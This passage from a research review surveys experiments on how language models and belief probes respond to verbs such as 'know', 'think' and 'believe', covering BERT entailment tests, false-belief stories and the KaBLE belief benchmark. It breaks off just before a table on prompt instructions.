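These percentages understate BERT's performance. Ross and Pavlick found that the rank correlation between BERT's scores and human ones was 0.63 for plain sentences and 0.57 for negated ones, so BERT did respond to negation. Its errors came mainly from exaggerating the veridicality bias. Where people leaned towards "true", BERT answered "entailment" with near certainty, so it did badly on the large group of verbs that should imply nothing. Its 29% on negated factive verbs is a more serious failure, because negation is the defining test for those verbs.

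In one test of whether BERT was responding to the verb itself, Ross and Pavlick replaced the main verb of a sentence with another verb. If BERT relied on the verb, its answers to the altered sentences should resemble its usual answers for the inserted verb. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions of answers are identical and grows as they differ. When they inserted factive verbs into negated sentences, BERT's answers followed the verb, diverging by 0.01 from the usual pattern for those verbs and by 0.43 from the pattern for the dataset as a whole. The answers also followed "forget to" and "fail to", for which the divergences were 0.06 and 1.40.

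A detector for single words would react to a verb wherever it appeared, so Ross and Pavlick also inserted the verbs into the complement, where they should make no difference. BERT passed easily for "forget" and "fail" in plain sentences, where its answers were within 0.04 of its overall pattern and 1.36 away from the pattern for those verbs. The result was less clear for factive verbs in plain sentences. BERT's answers were slightly closer to the factive pattern (0.02) than to the overall one (0.05), as if the verb still had some effect inside the complement. Ross and Pavlick call the evidence on position encouraging but not overwhelming.

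BERT was also sensitive to the type of complement. Inserting a factive verb such as "know" before a clause with "that" changed the answers (a distance of 0.01 from its usual pattern), but inserting it before "to", which is ungrammatical, changed them much less (0.48). BERT had therefore learned something about "know that", not just about "know". However, these comparisons use the distribution of answers across many sentences, so a close match does not mean that BERT got the individual sentences right.

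Researchers had found signs of verb knowledge in older networks too. In *Neural models of factuality*, Rudinger, White and Van Durme (2018) studied event factuality prediction, in which a model scores each event in a text from −3 (it certainly didn't happen) to +3 (it certainly did). They enlarged an existing dataset to 27,289 annotated words and trained LSTMs, a type of network that predates transformers. One version read the words in order, and another followed the sentence's grammatical structure.

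In one experiment, Rudinger and colleagues gave the networks information about verbs, including the signatures of 95 factive verbs and 92 implicative ones, such as "manage" and "fail". This hardly helped. On the new dataset, the correlation between the word-order network's scores and the human ones fell slightly, from 0.768 to 0.755, while on one older dataset it rose from 0.719 to 0.730. They suggest that the lists may have been redundant because the network could learn the same distinctions from its training texts, in which events after "manage to" had an average rating of 2.78 and events after "hope to" −2.49. Another possible explanation is that the verbs were too rare for better information about them to change the overall score much. The most frequent of the eight verbs they examined separately, "want to", appeared only 24 times in a development set of 2,642 events.

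*Lexicosyntactic Inference in Neural Models* tested the same networks more directly by hiding the verb. It used an enlarged version of MegaVeridicality, with 3,938 sentences such as "Someone knew that something happened" and its negation. In one condition the networks received the verb, and in the other they received a placeholder for an unknown word. The placeholder condition is the reverse of a verb-only baseline because it provides everything except the verb. Only the network that followed grammatical structure did significantly better with the verb. The word-order network and a hybrid of the two did about as well with only negation and sentence structure.

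The networks did worst on verbs that imply, without a "not", that their complement is false. People judged that the event in "Someone was misinformed that something happened" had not happened (−2.62), but the networks' combined prediction was that it had (1.37). They made the same mistake with "pretended that something happened" (−2.11 against 0.86). They made the opposite mistake with "didn't hesitate to do something", which implies that the person did it. Much of the networks' apparent understanding came from treating the absence of "not" as a sign that the event happened.

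Those LSTMs also did poorly on the CommitmentBank. In 2019 a BERT-based model reached 85% F1, a score that combines false alarms and misses, on the same passages recast as inference pairs. Each pair used the naturally occurring complement as the hypothesis. This avoids a problem in many NLI datasets, where crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses and their word choice alone often reveals the answer. The model's errors showed that it still missed part of what readers infer from context.

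### Whether models combine the verb with the rest of the sentence

Yanaka and colleagues showed that a model can correctly infer that the complement of "realize" is true and still fail to combine that inference with a second one. They trained BERT and an LSTM on two kinds of sentence pair. In the first, the answer depended only on the verb, so "Someone realized that a boy was playing a guitar" entails "A boy was playing a guitar". The second had no such verb, as in "A boy was playing a guitar", which entails "A kid was playing a guitar". The test combined the two steps, and the correct answer was "entailment" only if both steps were entailments. They used 15 veridical and 15 non-veridical verbs.

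The table compares their results for BERT and for people with those of a rule that uses only the verb and predicts "entailment" whenever the verb is veridical. The four groups are the same size.

| Verb | Does the hypothesis follow from the complement? | Correct answer | Verb-only rule | BERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veridical | yes | entailment | 100% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| Veridical | no | not entailment | 0% | 8.9% | 98.8% |
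| Non-veridical | yes | not entailment | 100% | 100.0% | 44.9% |
| Non-veridical | no | not entailment | 100% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| All | | | 75% | 77.2% | 85.5% |

An example from the second row has the premise "Someone remembered that a cat was playing with a device" and the hypothesis "The boy was enthusiastically playing in the mud". BERT nearly always answered "entailment" to such pairs because "remembered" is veridical. The LSTM always did, scoring 0.0%. Both models had the separate skills needed. On new examples of the two training tasks, BERT scored 99.2% and 89.1%. It had learned little more than the verb-only rule, which is not apparent from its overall score of 77.2%.

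This happened because the verb alone determined the answer whenever a training pair contained one of the 30 verbs, so nothing penalized a model for ignoring the rest of the pair. Reversing 10% of the labels made the verb less reliable but helped only slightly, raising BERT's score in the second row to 17.9%. Likewise, if the verb determines the label in the reports used to train a belief probe, nothing penalizes the probe for ignoring the rest of each report.

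Counterexamples worked much better. When Yanaka and colleagues added combined examples for four veridical verbs to the training data, BERT scored 100% on the whole test. They doubt that it had learned to chain two inferences, because accuracy also improved in models that had never trained on the second kind of pair. They think the models were matching the new examples to familiar patterns. So a few counterexamples can stop a classifier from relying on the verb, but the classifier may only be matching a better pattern.

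Basmov and colleagues embedded the premises of simple inferences under different verbs and tested models on them without training the models on the task. For example, "Crown Princess Mary of Denmark has given birth to a healthy baby boy" entails that someone has given birth. The inference still holds when the premise follows "We are happy that", but not when it follows "I hope". They used 23 expressions that preserve the inference, 21 of them factive, and 23 non-factive expressions that cancel it. The table shows how often each model answered "entailment" for pairs like these, where the hypothesis replaces a noun phrase with a word such as "someone".

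| Premise | Correct answer | People | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | LLaMA 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | entailment | 100% | 39.0% | 53.0% | 100% | 31.0% |
| After a factive or similar expression | entailment | 100% | 65.4% | 72.3% | 100% | 32.0% |
| After a non-factive expression | not entailment | 0% | 51.0% | 56.7% | 97.0% | 29.7% |

GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT answered "entailment" more often when the premise was embedded under either a factive or a non-factive expression than when it stood alone, even though non-factive verbs such as "hope" and "think" don't imply that their complements are true. Basmov and colleagues conclude that the models often disregarded the kind of expression. That slightly overstates the result for these pairs, since the kind of expression had some effect. Both models answered "entailment" about 15 points more often after factive expressions than after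 non-factive ones. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to reason step by step, it answered "entailment" less often after both kinds of expression than when the premise stood alone.

GPT-4 made nearly the opposite mistake to BERT in the second row of Yanaka and colleagues' test. BERT's answers followed the verb despite the rest of the sentence, while GPT-4 almost ignored the verb. It answered that someone had given birth even when the speaker only hoped so. GPT-4 did better on another set, with premises such as "I think she planted blue and purple pansies in the flower bed" and the hypothesis "She planted pansies in the flower bed". The non-factive expressions in that set lowered its "entailment" answers from 70% to 44%, compared with 1% for people. These figures come from one run with one prompt on the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and an earlier version tended to answer "neutral" instead.

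More recent work has studied other presupposition triggers. *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* (Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2026) examines the proviso problem, which concerns sentences such as "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife". Several formal theories predict only a conditional presupposition, that Theo has a wife if he hates sonnets, but readers simply conclude that he has a wife. The researchers tested RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two successors of BERT, and two small recent models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. Before any training on such conditionals, RoBERTa and DeBERTa agreed with human readers on all 900 original examples.

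The agreement was shallow. The premise "If Nadia attends the conference, she'll never watch Star Wars again" entails the hypothesis that Nadia has watched Star Wars. The researchers replaced "Star Wars" with "Titanic" in the premise only, so the hypothesis no longer followed. After fine-tuning on a dataset of similar conditionals, all four models scored below 4% on altered examples with "again". They kept answering "entailment" because a trigger stood in the usual place, whatever it was about. Results for possessives such as "his wetsuit" varied more, from 0% for DeBERTa to over 80% for Llama on one subset.

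During fine-tuning, the models also appear to have learned a new shortcut, which they applied where it was wrong. In the training data, "again" often appeared with the label "neutral" when the if-clause was related to the hypothesis. On one set of altered sentences, three of the models scored below 15% after fine-tuning, although all except Gemma had scored above 80% on the same sentences before it. A belief probe could learn to rely on a verb in the same way, but here the training changed the model itself.

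Azin and colleagues also estimated how much each word contributed to an answer. RoBERTa and DeBERTa both scored at least 99% on sentences the team had restructured, for instance by embedding part of them under "believes". The trigger words had 11 to 17 times the influence of an average word in RoBERTa, but less influence than an average word in DeBERTa. Models with similar accuracy can thus depend on a cue to very different degrees. The study did not include factive verbs, and its models are tiny by 2026 standards, so it doesn't show how a large current system handles "know" or "realize".

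### From answers to activations

A model computes its answers from its activations, so if changing only the verb changes the answer, the activations must differ somewhere. BERT's response to inserted verbs therefore shows that it carried information specific to each verb, but a linear probe may not be able to read that information from the layer and token a belief researcher chooses.

*Lexicosyntactic Inference in Neural Models* comes closer to this question. The researchers took the network's internal state at the verb inside the complement, such as "happened" in "Someone knew that something happened", and tested how well it reflected the identity of the outer verb, here "knew". They used canonical correlation analysis, a linear method that finds the weighted sums of two lists of numbers that correlate most strongly with each other. The outer verb was easier to recover from the word-order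 network than from the one that followed grammatical structure, yet only the latter benefited significantly from seeing the verb. The researchers suggest that this network had mixed the verb more thoroughly with the grammar, although the two networks also used different mathematical functions internally, which may account for part of the difference.

A belief probe could exploit a verb by recognizing the individual word, as Hewitt and Liang's linear probe did when it learned random tags, or by detecting something that several verbs have in common. If "knows", "realizes" and "discovers" all shift the activations in a similar direction because they imply a true complement, a probe trained only on "knows" would also work on "realizes". A researcher who tests the probe on verbs absent from its training set might then wrongly conclude that it doesn't depend on the verb, when it has found the model's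 representation of veridicality. None of these experiments looked for such a direction, but one is plausible because BERT reproduced the broad pattern of human ratings across 137 verbs.

None of them trained a belief probe either, so they can't show that any published probe relies on verbs. Whether a probe does depends on how closely the verb and the label were correlated in its training texts. Yanaka and colleagues' second row suggests a way to check. "Anna knows that the book is in the box or the drawer" contains a factive verb but doesn't attribute to Anna the belief that the book is in the box. A probe that infers that belief from "knows" will misclassify the sentence.

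## False-belief stories in which the verb changes

The inference experiments used isolated sentences, where the verb is often the only evidence about the complement. In a story, the events determine what a character believes, so the verb in the last sentence shouldn't change the answer. If Sean watched Anna move his book, he knows where it is, whether the story ends with "Sean thinks the book is in the" or with "Sean goes to get the book from the". Two research groups have compared how language models complete these endings. After "thinks", many models lean towards the book's old location, as if Sean held a false belief. People lean the same way, but what Sean saw affects their answers more.

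### The passages and the measure

The passages in all these experiments come from *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022). In each of the 12 scenarios, one character puts an object in a start location and a second character moves it to an end location. In the false-belief version of one scenario, Sean puts his book in a box and later goes to the kitchen. While he is away, Anna moves the book to a basket. Sean then returns, wanting to read. In the true-belief version, Sean watches Anna move the book before he goes to the kitchen.

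The last sentence stops just before the location. It is either "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the". In both cases, the correct next word is "box" if Sean was away and "basket" if he watched.

Each scenario has 16 versions because the researchers independently varied four things: whether the character saw the move, which ending the passage has, which location it mentions first and which it mentions last. That makes 192 passages, with 48 for each combination of ending and what the character saw. Every passage mentions each location twice, and the order varies, so a model has no advantage if it repeats the most recent or most frequent location. Each ending occurs equally often with true and false beliefs, so a verb-only baseline would score 50% on the mismatch label.

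The researchers don't ask the model a question. They read off the probabilities it assigns to the two locations as the next word and compute

log-odds = log p(start) − log p(end).

In an invented example, a model gives "box" a probability of 0.40 and "basket" 0.10 after "Sean thinks the book is in the". The base-2 log-odds of "box" over "basket" are then log₂(0.40/0.10) = 2. If the model gives both words 0.20 after "Sean goes to get the book from the", the log-odds are 0, so changing the ending lowers them by 2. An answer counts as correct if the log-odds are positive in a false-belief passage or negative in a true-belief passage.

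In 2022, Trott and colleagues tested one version of GPT-3, which got 74.5% of the passages right. It leaned towards the start location after "thinks" and towards the end location after "goes to get". The log-odds differed by 2.93 between the two verbs. In natural logarithms, this means the odds of the start location over the end location were about 19 times as high after "thinks". Trott and colleagues noted that a model could learn from ordinary text that explicit belief verbs are associated with false beliefs, but they didn't pursue the point.

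They also had 1,156 people each read one passage and type the missing word. Of the 613 whose answers they kept, 82.7% answered correctly. Most of the others had failed a question about where the object really was. Including those people and dropping only answers that name neither location lowers human accuracy to 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's. The researchers think inattention explains most of the failures, but the human figures depend on that judgement.

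### The same shift in models and people

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on 41 open-weight models from five families, including Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2. Only 14 (34%) gave reliably different answers depending on whether the character had seen the move. The best model scored 74.5%, the same as GPT-3, and the average was 56.4%, not far above chance.

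To measure the effect of the verb, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to each model's answers that predicted "start" or "end" from the ending, what the character saw and the order of the locations. The coefficient for the ending is the change in the log-odds of a "start" answer when the passage ends with the action sentence instead of "thinks", so a negative coefficient means more "start" answers after "thinks". Across the 41 models, the mean coefficient was −1.6 and the median was −1.08.

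The same regression on the human answers from 2022 gave −1.02. A reader who would answer "start" half the time after "goes to get" would do so nearly three-quarters of the time after "thinks". The human result is at the 49th percentile of the models' results.

The comparison is rough because each model gives one fixed answer per passage, which can produce extreme coefficients. The coefficients ranged from −11.67 to 1.5, so the median is a better guide than the mean. But when Trott and colleagues instead compared the plain difference in the share of "start" answers, people again fell in the middle of the models.

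Whether the character had seen the move affected people's answers considerably more than those of any of the 41 models. The verb affected a typical model's answers about as much as a person's, so its influence relative to that of the story's events was much greater in the model.

Larger models were more accurate, by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, but they also shifted more after "thinks". In a supplementary test of seven larger models, all responded both to what the character saw and to the ending. The best, Llama 3 70B Instruct, scored 73.4%.

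### Why accuracy rises in some stories and falls in others

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, ran the passages on 17 open-weight models from six families. They analysed whether each answer was correct rather than which location the model chose. They found that "thinks" made models more accurate when the character had missed the move and less accurate when the character had seen it.

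Their results for OLMo 2 show how large the crossover can be. OLMo 2's developers have released its training data and many checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The table gives accuracy at the end of pre-training, the long initial phase in which a model learns to predict text. The last two columns are averages calculated from the others.

| Size of OLMo 2 | Missed the move, "goes to get" | Missed the move, "thinks" | Saw the move, "goes to get" | Saw the move, "thinks" | Both, "goes to get" | Both, "thinks" |
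|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 29% | 77% | 75% | 51% | 52% |
| 7B | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% | 52% | 63% |
| 13B | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% | 72% | 56% |
| 32B | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% | 79% | 67% |

For the 13B model, "thinks" raised accuracy on false beliefs from 54.2% to 93.8% and lowered accuracy on true beliefs from 89.6% to 18.8%. The paper states in one sentence that making the attitude explicit hurts false-belief reasoning, but its table, regression and discussion elsewhere show the opposite.

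The crossover and the shift that Trott and colleagues measured are the same effect. The start location is the right answer only in false-belief passages, so anything that makes a model choose it more often raises accuracy on those passages and lowers it on true-belief ones. After "thinks", the 13B model chose the start location in 94% of false-belief passages and 81% of true-belief ones, so what the character saw changed its answers by only 13 percentage points. After "goes to get", the shares were 54% and 10%, a difference of 44 points.

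False-belief stories that use "thinks" are not enough to show that the 13B model has mastered the task. It answered almost all of them correctly, but a program that always names the old location would score 100%. On the flip hypothesis, a cue such as "does not see" makes a model reverse its judgement about reality. In this model, "thinks" came close to working as such a cue, even in stories where the character had watched everything.

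The 7B model, by contrast, named the end location almost every time after "goes to get", whatever the character had seen. Its answer depended on the story only after "thinks", when it chose the start location in 56% of false-belief passages and 31% of true-belief ones. A strong bias toward either location can hide what a model has extracted from the events, so a poor score with one ending doesn't show that the model lacks the information.

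Across all 17 models, the regression gave a coefficient of −1.11 for the action ending and 2.07 (95% interval 1.70 to 2.46) for its interaction with true belief. With false belief as the reference category, the action ending cuts the odds of a correct answer to about a third in false-belief passages. In true-belief passages the two coefficients add up to 0.96, so the ending multiplies the odds by about 2.6.

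Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that the effect of the ending was about equally strong in small and large models, while Trott and colleagues found that it was stronger in larger models. The two studies' samples overlap only partly, and their regressions measure different things. Both studies found that larger models do better on false beliefs, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues also found that they do worse on true ones.

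### Instruction training and reasoning training

Developers usually train a model further after pre-training, either to follow instructions or to write out intermediate reasoning before answering. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that these two kinds of training affected the crossover differently. In models without further training, replacing "thinks" with "goes to get" cut the odds of a correct false-belief answer to about a third of what they were with "thinks". In instruction-trained models it cut them to about half, and in reasoning-trained models to about a ninth. Reasoning training also lowered accuracy on true beliefs.

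The estimate for reasoning models is imprecise. Only two of the six model families, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, included any, and the interval runs from a slight worsening to a very large one. Kouwenhoven and colleagues scored every model on the probability of the next word, so models trained to write out their reasoning had to answer without doing so.

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, reached a more favourable conclusion in January 2026. They let models reason in full and tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini, and Claude with its reasoning switched on and off. On first-order Sally–Anne stories, the classic false-belief task, every model scored perfectly. They also wrote altered versions of simple theory-of-mind stories, in which a small change makes the stock answer wrong. Over 14 such items, Claude averaged 0.71 out of 1 with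 reasoning and 0.50 without. They concluded that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, without giving them a new kind of ability.

De Haan and colleagues' Sally–Anne stories all involved false beliefs, so a model that attributes false beliefs too readily would also have scored perfectly. The altered stories are more informative. No model fully solved the two types in which a character can see an object's new position because the object is in a transparent container or on top of something. In one story, Lin moves a flower from a chest to a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude's reasoning summary described this as a classic false-belief task and predicted that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models fail because they can't picture the scene. The models may instead have recognized a familiar plot and supplied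 its usual ending, which would also mean attributing a false belief to a character who can see where the object is.

The paper reprints benchmark results from an earlier study that did separate true from false beliefs. The benchmark, ParaphrasedToMi, consists of reworded stories in the Sally–Anne style.

| Model | False-belief accuracy | True-belief accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
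| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1-preview | 100.0% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% | 68.3% |

With more reasoning, o3-mini rose from 62.5% to 99.5% on false beliefs, but its average stayed at 64% because it lost as much on true beliefs. This looks like the lopsided pattern that Kouwenhoven and colleagues found, in models that did write out their reasoning. But more reasoning improved o1 on true beliefs, from 37% to 49%, and the reasoning model QwQ did much better on true beliefs (90%) than on false ones (27.5%).

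The two papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Reasoning helps models with false beliefs and with some deliberately misleading stories, but the reprinted results give little reason to think that it stops models from attributing false beliefs to characters who don't hold them. The results also can't show whether "thinks" contributes to these errors, because nobody varied the verb.

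### The character who moved the object

To answer about Sean in a true-belief passage, a model has to remember that he was watching. It doesn't need to do this for Anna, who moved the book herself. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) changed the name in the last sentence of all 192 passages to that of the character who moved the object. In one scenario, Marta moves some wine from the garage to the fridge while David is out or watching. The passage then ends with "Marta thinks the wine is in the" or "Marta goes to get the wine from the", and the answer is always "fridge".

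After "thinks", OLMo 2 13B on average gave the garage the higher probability. Among the seven models tested, only the smallest, with 14 million parameters, made the same error. In the regression on the 13B model's log-odds, the ending had a coefficient of 3.19 in size. Since the paper uses base-2 logarithms, "thinks" made the garage about nine times as likely relative to the fridge. (The paper prints the coefficient as −3.19 with "goes to get" as the reference level, which would reverse the effect, but its text describes a shift towards the start location after "thinks".)

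David's beliefs also affected the answers, although the sentence was about Marta. When David had missed the move, the model's odds of choosing the garage were about 2.5 times as high (coefficient 1.35). A model that accurately tracked who knew what would have kept David's beliefs separate from Marta's.

Rivière and colleagues wrote four factual endings for each passage, such as "At the end of the story, the shovel was in the". OLMo 2 13B generally completed the endings about the object's first location, its last location and who had moved it more accurately than the belief sentences, and it learned to do so earlier in training. It did badly on endings about who had first put the object in its place, where it tended to name the character who moved it later. The errors on belief sentences were therefore not simply failures to track the object. The model could often correctly name Marta as the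 person who had moved the wine and the fridge as its location, yet still complete "Marta thinks the wine is in the" with "garage".

Sensitivity to "thinks" in the original passages appeared only near the end of the first stage of pre-training, which covered 5 trillion tokens. At that point, accuracy on true beliefs with "thinks" dropped suddenly, while accuracy on false beliefs with "goes to get" rose. Both changes are shifts towards the start location, so the model may have learned something more general than a fact about "thinks", such as how these kinds of stories usually end. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also found that the crossover emerged during pre-training.

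Later training didn't remove this effect. In the 13B model, accuracy after "thinks" hardly changed across the later stages, though false-belief accuracy after "goes to get" improved markedly.

The model had almost certainly not memorized these passages. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the sources of OLMo 2's training data and found no copies, only a few links to the project's archive pages. The data could still contain similar stories, since Sally–Anne stories are common in psychology texts.

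### A word association or a pragmatic inference

One explanation is that models have learned a surface association. If "thinks" often introduces false or doubtful claims in the training texts, a model can come to expect a false complement after it, regardless of the story. The alternative is that models reproduce a reasonable inference from the narrator's choice of "thinks" over "knows", which hints that Sean is wrong. This hint is called the anti-presupposition of "thinks", and Kouwenhoven and colleagues and Trott and colleagues both connect their results to it.

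People shifted in the same direction, by about as much as the median model, so a probe or model that responds to "thinks" in this way isn't necessarily making a mistake that a human reader would avoid. The task also makes readers more likely to infer from "thinks" that the belief is false, because it measures which word is likely to come next. "Sean thinks the book is in the basket" is an odd thing to write about someone who has just watched the book go into the basket, so even a reader who knows what Sean believes might hesitate over it.

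But a hint from the verb shouldn't override what the story makes clear. For most people it didn't, since what the character saw had a large effect on their answers. OLMo 2 13B named the old location in 81% of the "thinks" passages where the character had seen the move, which is much more than a hint would justify. Its answers about Marta are even harder to justify on pragmatic grounds. However, nobody tested people on the Marta passages, so it isn't known how much "thinks" would mislead human readers there.

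The two explanations also overlap. Trott and colleagues suggest that the hint of doubt may be a conventional part of what "thinks" conveys, which a model could learn from the words that appear around it. They offer this as a reason why models match people on the verb but not on the events, since following a false-belief story may require a model to keep track of the situation and each character's beliefs. Kouwenhoven and colleagues similarly argue that the crossover doesn't prove that models lack theory of mind, because the verb and the familiar plot could be interfering with a real ability.

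Changing the speaker could help to separate pragmatic inference from word association, since the pragmatic hint depends on a speaker who knows the facts. For example, a neighbour who has seen nothing could say the last sentence, "Sean thinks the book is in the". A reader drawing the pragmatic inference should then be less inclined to conclude that Sean is wrong, because the neighbour couldn't have said "knows" anyway. A model relying on an association with the word "thinks" should shift as much as before. None of these studies included such a version.

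Under either explanation, the ending must change the activations at the end of the passage, since it changes the answers. This is a problem for anyone training a probe for false belief, because the probe could respond to that difference, though behaviour alone can't show that any probe does. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested the activations more directly with a "think" steering vector, an experiment that belongs with the other interventions.

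### What the two endings leave open

Each of these experiments compares "thinks" with a single alternative, and that alternative isn't neutral. Both 2026 papers from Trott's group sometimes describe it as "looks for the book in the", but the sample passages read "goes to get the wine from the". Someone can look for a book in an empty box, whereas "goes to get the book from the box" suggests that the book is there. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from "goes to get" making models more likely to name the true location, rather than from "thinks" making them less likely to. This seems likely for OLMo 2 7B, which named the true location almost every time after "goes to get". Testing an ending with "looks for" would help to show how much each wording contributes.

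The passages also have a weakness as training material for probes. The last verb is balanced, but in the published examples the character "watches" the move in the true-belief versions and is away or "doesn't see" it in the false-belief versions. A classifier could predict the mismatch label from those words alone, so high accuracy from a mismatch probe trained on the passages wouldn't show that the probe had found a representation of belief. The passages are well suited to measuring how the ending affects a model's answers.

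The experiments that varied the verb covered GPT-3 and open-weight models with at most 72 billion parameters. Trott and colleagues (2026) left out closed frontier systems because developers disclose too little about how they train and run them. GPT-5 and Claude did well on de Haan and colleagues' standard stories, but those stories didn't vary the verb, so the size of its effect in current frontier systems is unknown.

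None of the experiments with these passages included a factive verb, so they can't distinguish an effect of "thinks" from an effect of mental-state verbs in general. Kouwenhoven and colleagues acknowledge that their finding rests on two verbs and propose adding others, such as "believe" and "assume", but the factive verb "knows" would be more informative. When Sean has watched the move, the correct ending to "Sean knows that the book is in the" is "basket". If a model shifted towards "box" there too, its error would have to come from something the two verbs share, such as describing a mental state. If it shifted only after "thinks", that would support the explanation based on non-factive verbs. The comparison works only for true beliefs, since neither location makes a sensible ending when Sean has missed the move.

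The available evidence on verbs of knowing is correlational. Kozachenko, Guiomar and Stanczak (2025), in *On the Role of Linguistic Features in LLM Performance*, annotated 2,860 theory-of-mind stories and compared the accuracy of six models on them. Accuracy was 4% to 10% higher on stories with knowledge verbs and 5% to 9% lower on stories with markers of contrast. The models scored 74% to 95% on complex stories that spelled out mental states, and 51% to 77% on simpler ones that left them implicit. Kozachenko and colleagues suggest that the models may rely on surface cues. But stories that contain "knows" can also differ from the rest in plot, length and the question asked, and stating what a character knows reveals part of the answer. Like the controlled experiments, these figures show that accuracy varies with mental-state words, but they don't isolate the effect of any one verb.

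## Belief reports in which the verb, hedge or negation changes

The sentence "I believe that humans use only 10% of their brains" states the speaker's belief outright. A listener can confirm that the speaker believes this without knowing anything about brains. Unlike the story about Sean's book, the sentence doesn't require the listener to work out who saw what. Language models often deny that the speaker holds the belief because the claim about brains is false. How often they do so depends on the verb, the hedge and whether the report is negated.

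### The KaBLE benchmark

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested this with KaBLE, a benchmark built from 1,000 statements on subjects such as history, mathematics and medicine. Half are true, and the researchers made the other half false by changing a key detail. They used the statements in 13 tasks, for a total of 13,000 questions.

In the task most relevant to belief reports, the model reads "I believe that X" and answers "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is always yes, because the question is about the speaker's belief, not whether X is true. For a probe, the protagonist label is always "true" and only the reality label varies.

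In the preprint, models confirmed 92.1% of the beliefs when X was true and 54.4% when it was false. The published study covered 24 models. Nature Asia's press release, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), reports that GPT-4o (May 2024) and later models were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6% less likely. *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025) reports that GPT-4o fell from 98.2% on true beliefs to 64.4% on false ones, and DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

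A lack of factual knowledge can't explain this gap, because a model that couldn't distinguish true statements from false ones couldn't treat them differently. When asked only whether a statement was true, the newer models answered correctly about 91% of the time for both true and false statements.

The gap almost disappeared in the third person for the newer models. After "Mary believes that X", false claims lowered their accuracy by only 1.6%, compared with 15.5% for the older models. Most belief probes use texts about characters like Mary, so the first-person results may exaggerate the problem for those probes.

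Dolan reports that Llama 3.3 70B confirmed 94.2% of false beliefs when asked "Do I believe that X?" but 63.6% when asked "Do I really believe that X?" Some of that drop may be reasonable, since "really" can invite doubt about whether the speaker is sincere. The models also handled "know" inconsistently in questions about nested knowledge, such as "James knows that Mary knows X". They sometimes relied on the rule that knowledge implies truth and sometimes dismissed what the characters knew as irrelevant.

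### Eighteen ways to report a belief

KaBLE's belief reports all use "believe". Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated the first-person task with 18 expressions:

- positive: "believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain"
- confidence: "am confident", and "am X% confident" with X at 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100
- evidential: "vaguely remember", "was told", "read online"
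- negative: "don't believe", "don't think", "don't suppose", "seriously doubt"

They tested ten open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on all 1,000 statements with each expression. The correct answer was again always yes. The accuracy gap is accuracy on true claims minus accuracy on false ones. The table gives averages over the ten models, and the row for "believe" is calculated from the models' individual scores.

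| Expression | Accuracy, true claims | Accuracy, false claims | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| vaguely remember | 83.2% | 33.4% | +49.8 |
| believe | 89.2% | 61.7% | +27.5 |
| am 80% confident | 79.0% | 57.0% | +22.0 |
| seriously doubt | 54.4% | 69.1% | −14.7 |

"Am certain" had a gap of 49 points, nearly as large as the gap for "vaguely remember". The four positive expressions averaged 86.2% on true claims and 48.3% on false ones. "Believe", the only one of the four in the original benchmark, had a smaller gap than the rest.

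The gap varied widely between models. After "believe", it was 3 points for Gemma 3 27B and 7 for Llama 3.3 70B, but 61 for Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. Four models account for about three-quarters of the average gap. Llama 3.3 70B confirmed 93% of the false beliefs, close to its 94.2% in the published KaBLE study, which suggests that the measurement is fairly stable.

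Nguyen and Salim checked whether models preferred the first option, which was normally "Yes". Moving "Yes" to second or third place made little difference. The models could still have preferred the word itself, and always answering "yes" would earn a perfect score on the task. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model tracks beliefs, and the errors are more informative.

The template as printed also inserts the expression unchanged into both the statement and the question, which would produce "Do I don't believe that X?" and "Do I was told that X?" If the models received those questions, the ungrammatical wording could cause some of the differences between expressions.

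### Checking the claim instead of the belief

Nguyen and Salim attribute the errors to task confusion, in which the model answers whether X is true when the question is whether the user believes it. In one example, Gemma 3 12B was asked to confirm that the user "supposed" a false claim about the First Crusade. It answered no, pointing out that the claim named the wrong pope and the wrong religion.

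Another language model classified 9,000 written chains of reasoning and labelled 42.9% as fact-checking. On false claims, answers were right 25.1% of the time with fact-checking and 75.8% without it. This is only a correlation, because the study did not control when the models fact-checked. They may have done so more often on items they would have got wrong anyway.

A better test was to add an instruction to the prompt. One version required the model to fact-check before answering, another said it "may or may not" do so, and a third told it "your job is not fact checking". The table shows accuracy on false claims.

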